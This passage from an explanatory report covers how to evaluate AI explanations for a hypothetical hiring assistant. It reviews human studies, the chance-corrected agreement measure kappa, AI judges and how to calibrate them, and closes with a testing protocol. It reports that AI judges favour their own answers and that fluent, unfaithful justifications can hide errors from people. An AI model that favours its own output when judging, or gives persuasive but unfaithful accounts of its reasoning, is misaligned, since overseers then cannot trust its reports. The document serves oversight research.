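| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only in part, since the chain of thought made people accept many more right answers but no more wrong ones, and the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 percentage points. Showing arguments for and against gave the best result on wrong answers, about 7 points better than showing nothing. That improvement could be chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and the standard error of a difference is also about 7 points.

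In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. Yet another model had written that argument afterwards and had played no part in producing the answer. If the employer chose between explanations by asking applicants which was more helpful, it could easily pick the less faithful one.

### When explanations help people catch errors

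Explanations helped people in one recent experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while people who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. People who saw explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't, but they still missed more than half. Each group had only 20 people.

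The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing picture in a pattern. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%).

A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the passage, sentence by sentence, while a description of shapes is harder to check. But the task cannot be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no overall gain. Cohen and colleagues gave one group the expert-written explanations from that study, and this group scored only 55.5%. Those explanations were at most two sentences long, which may have left readers little to check.

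Other work suggests that people need something to check an explanation against. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tried to make models' justifications more useful for spotting errors. Adding outside information helped, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at a maths problem or the result of a fact-check, but changing the style or expressed confidence did not. These results come from AI judges, not people.

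Zhu and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to give justifications that were less useful for catching errors. The difference was mainly in the wrong answers, where fluent writing may hide signs of the mistake. The employer should therefore not expect a more accurate model to make the manager's job easier. Printing the relevant lines of the CV beside each reason would help more. A manager who reads "limited experience of managing budgets" beside a CV entry showing six years of budget work would need no expertise to notice the error.

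### Four tasks that measure more than approval

Barez and colleagues propose four tasks for testing whether an explanation improves people's understanding of a model. They designed the tasks for explanations of a model's internals, but the tasks also suit the hiring assistant.

| Task | What people do in the hiring case | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behavior | Predict the recommendation on new CVs | Predictions made without the explanation |
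| Finding the cause of an error | Say what led to a faulty assessment | Accuracy and time without the explanation |
| Proposing a fix | Rewrite the instructions so that the fault disappears | Success of fixes proposed without the explanation |
| Agreement | State independently which facts the explanation blames | Agreement expected by chance |

The prediction and repair tasks come closest to testing faithfulness, because people's answers are checked against the assistant's behavior. But these tasks also measure simulatability, and people may do well for reasons unrelated to the model's actual mechanism. Testing whether people can find the cause of a fault requires knowing the true cause, so the employer has to introduce the fault, for instance by adding a bad instruction.

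Agreement needs a correction for chance. Suppose two managers read 100 explanations and each decides that 80 of them blame the gap. If they decided at random, they would still agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the managers agree on 74 explanations, kappa is 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The explanations are then too vague, because two careful readers interpret them differently. Even with a high kappa, the explanations could be false, because kappa measures only whether readers understand them the same way.

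Any long text can raise confidence, so a study that compares a group given an explanation with a group given none should add another group that receives a false explanation of the same length and tone. If that group does as well as the group given the real explanation, the real explanation's content did not help.

These studies are expensive, and the choice of participants affects the result. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in the field where people use it, or the reverse.

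### Using AI models as judges

Researchers use AI models instead of people mainly to reduce cost. A model can assess thousands of explanations in a day, and *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes AI judges as a practical substitute for costly human studies. In that paper, a model predicts behavior on new inputs, as in the work of Mayne and colleagues. This is safer than having a model rate an explanation out of ten, because researchers can check the prediction against the actual output.

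How well AI judges agree with people depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues compared three small commercial models with 19 students who assessed answers to maths problems. When the models saw only the answers and could not reason first, their agreement with the students was close to chance (kappa 0.065). With the justifications, agreement was moderate (kappa about 0.5). Even perfect agreement would not show that a judge measures faithfulness, because if people are rating plausibility, a model that matches their ratings measures plausibility too.

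AI judges have biases of their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several from earlier research, including preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers and a certain tone. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions. It also cites evidence that judges favour text that a language model can easily predict, which is one form of preference for fluency.

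Ansari and colleagues studied whether AI judges prefer their own text. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. All eight models favoured themselves, placing their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other models did. A scoring guide did not remove the bias, and telling the models who wrote each answer reduced it only slightly.

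Choosing a different model from the same company may not solve the problem. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports signs that models built on Alibaba's Qwen also favour one another. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families.

### Who checks the judge?

Suppose the hiring assistant's supplier offers a second closed model that certifies the assistant's explanations. The second model reads the same text as the employer and cannot see the assistant's activations unless the supplier has built it to do so. The employer also cannot inspect how it reaches its verdict. If the employer asks the second model why it approved an explanation, its answer is another self-explanation, which would need its own judge, and each added judge would raise the same problem.

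The employer can measure how often a judge is wrong without understanding how it works. This requires cases with known answers. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with an illogical version. They then asked three models whether that step followed from the ones before it. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the faulty steps and o4-mini caught 92.0%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the sound steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini.

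False alarms matter a great deal when most explanations are sound. If 200 of 1,000 steps are faulty, o4-mini would flag about 184 of them along with 83 sound ones, so 69% of its flags would be right. DeepSeek would flag 189 faulty steps and 237 sound ones, and only 44% of its flags would be right. Someone who knows the error rates can also correct the total:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

Here $q$ is the share of cases that the judge flags, $d$ is the share of faulty cases it catches, $f$ is its false alarm rate and $p$ is the estimated share of cases that are faulty. For o4-mini, $q$ is 0.267, so $p$ is (0.267 − 0.104) / (0.920 − 0.104), or 0.20, which matches the true share. The formula estimates the share of faulty cases but doesn't identify them.

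Calibration works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the real cases as on the test cases. A judge that finds illogical steps in maths may miss a false reason for rejecting an applicant. Judges also seem poor at noticing omissions. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from solutions, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. This could matter a great deal to the applicant, because an explanation that leaves out the gap may look complete.

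The source of the known answers matters too. GPT-4.1 produced Mittal and Arike's reference scores for completeness after seeing the deleted steps, but it was also one of the judges. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead uses chains of thought that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg would object to such labels. Planted rules avoid both problems, so calibrating a judge on them stops the regress, provided that the planted cases resemble the real ones.

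### A protocol for the hiring assistant

Suppose the employer wants to tell applicants that the assistant usually rejects CVs with a gap of more than two years. It could judge this explanation as follows:

1. Test the claim on the assistant first, by closing the gap in several CVs and running them again. If the claim fails, readers' opinions of it are irrelevant.
2. Prepare ten new pairs of CVs. In some pairs, change the gap, and in others, change something the explanation does not mention. Run every version 100 times to find the assistant's usual recommendation.
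3. Recruit people like the real readers and divide them at random into three groups of 40. Give one group the explanation, another a false explanation of the same length and tone, and the last no explanation.
4. Show everyone the recommendation for one CV in each pair, then ask them to predict the other and say how confident they are. With 400 predictions per group, a rise from 60% to 70% correct is about three standard errors, or somewhat fewer because each person makes ten predictions.
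5. Use the explanation only if it clearly improves predictions compared with both other groups. If it raises only confidence, rewrite it or withdraw it.
6. If there are too many explanations for people to check, use models from at least two companies other than the supplier. Hide who wrote each explanation, shuffle the order and keep the lengths similar.
7. Calibrate these judges on assessments with a planted instruction, including explanations that leave the instruction out. Repeat this whenever a judge's version changes, and have people recheck a random sample of the explanations it approved as well as those it rejected.
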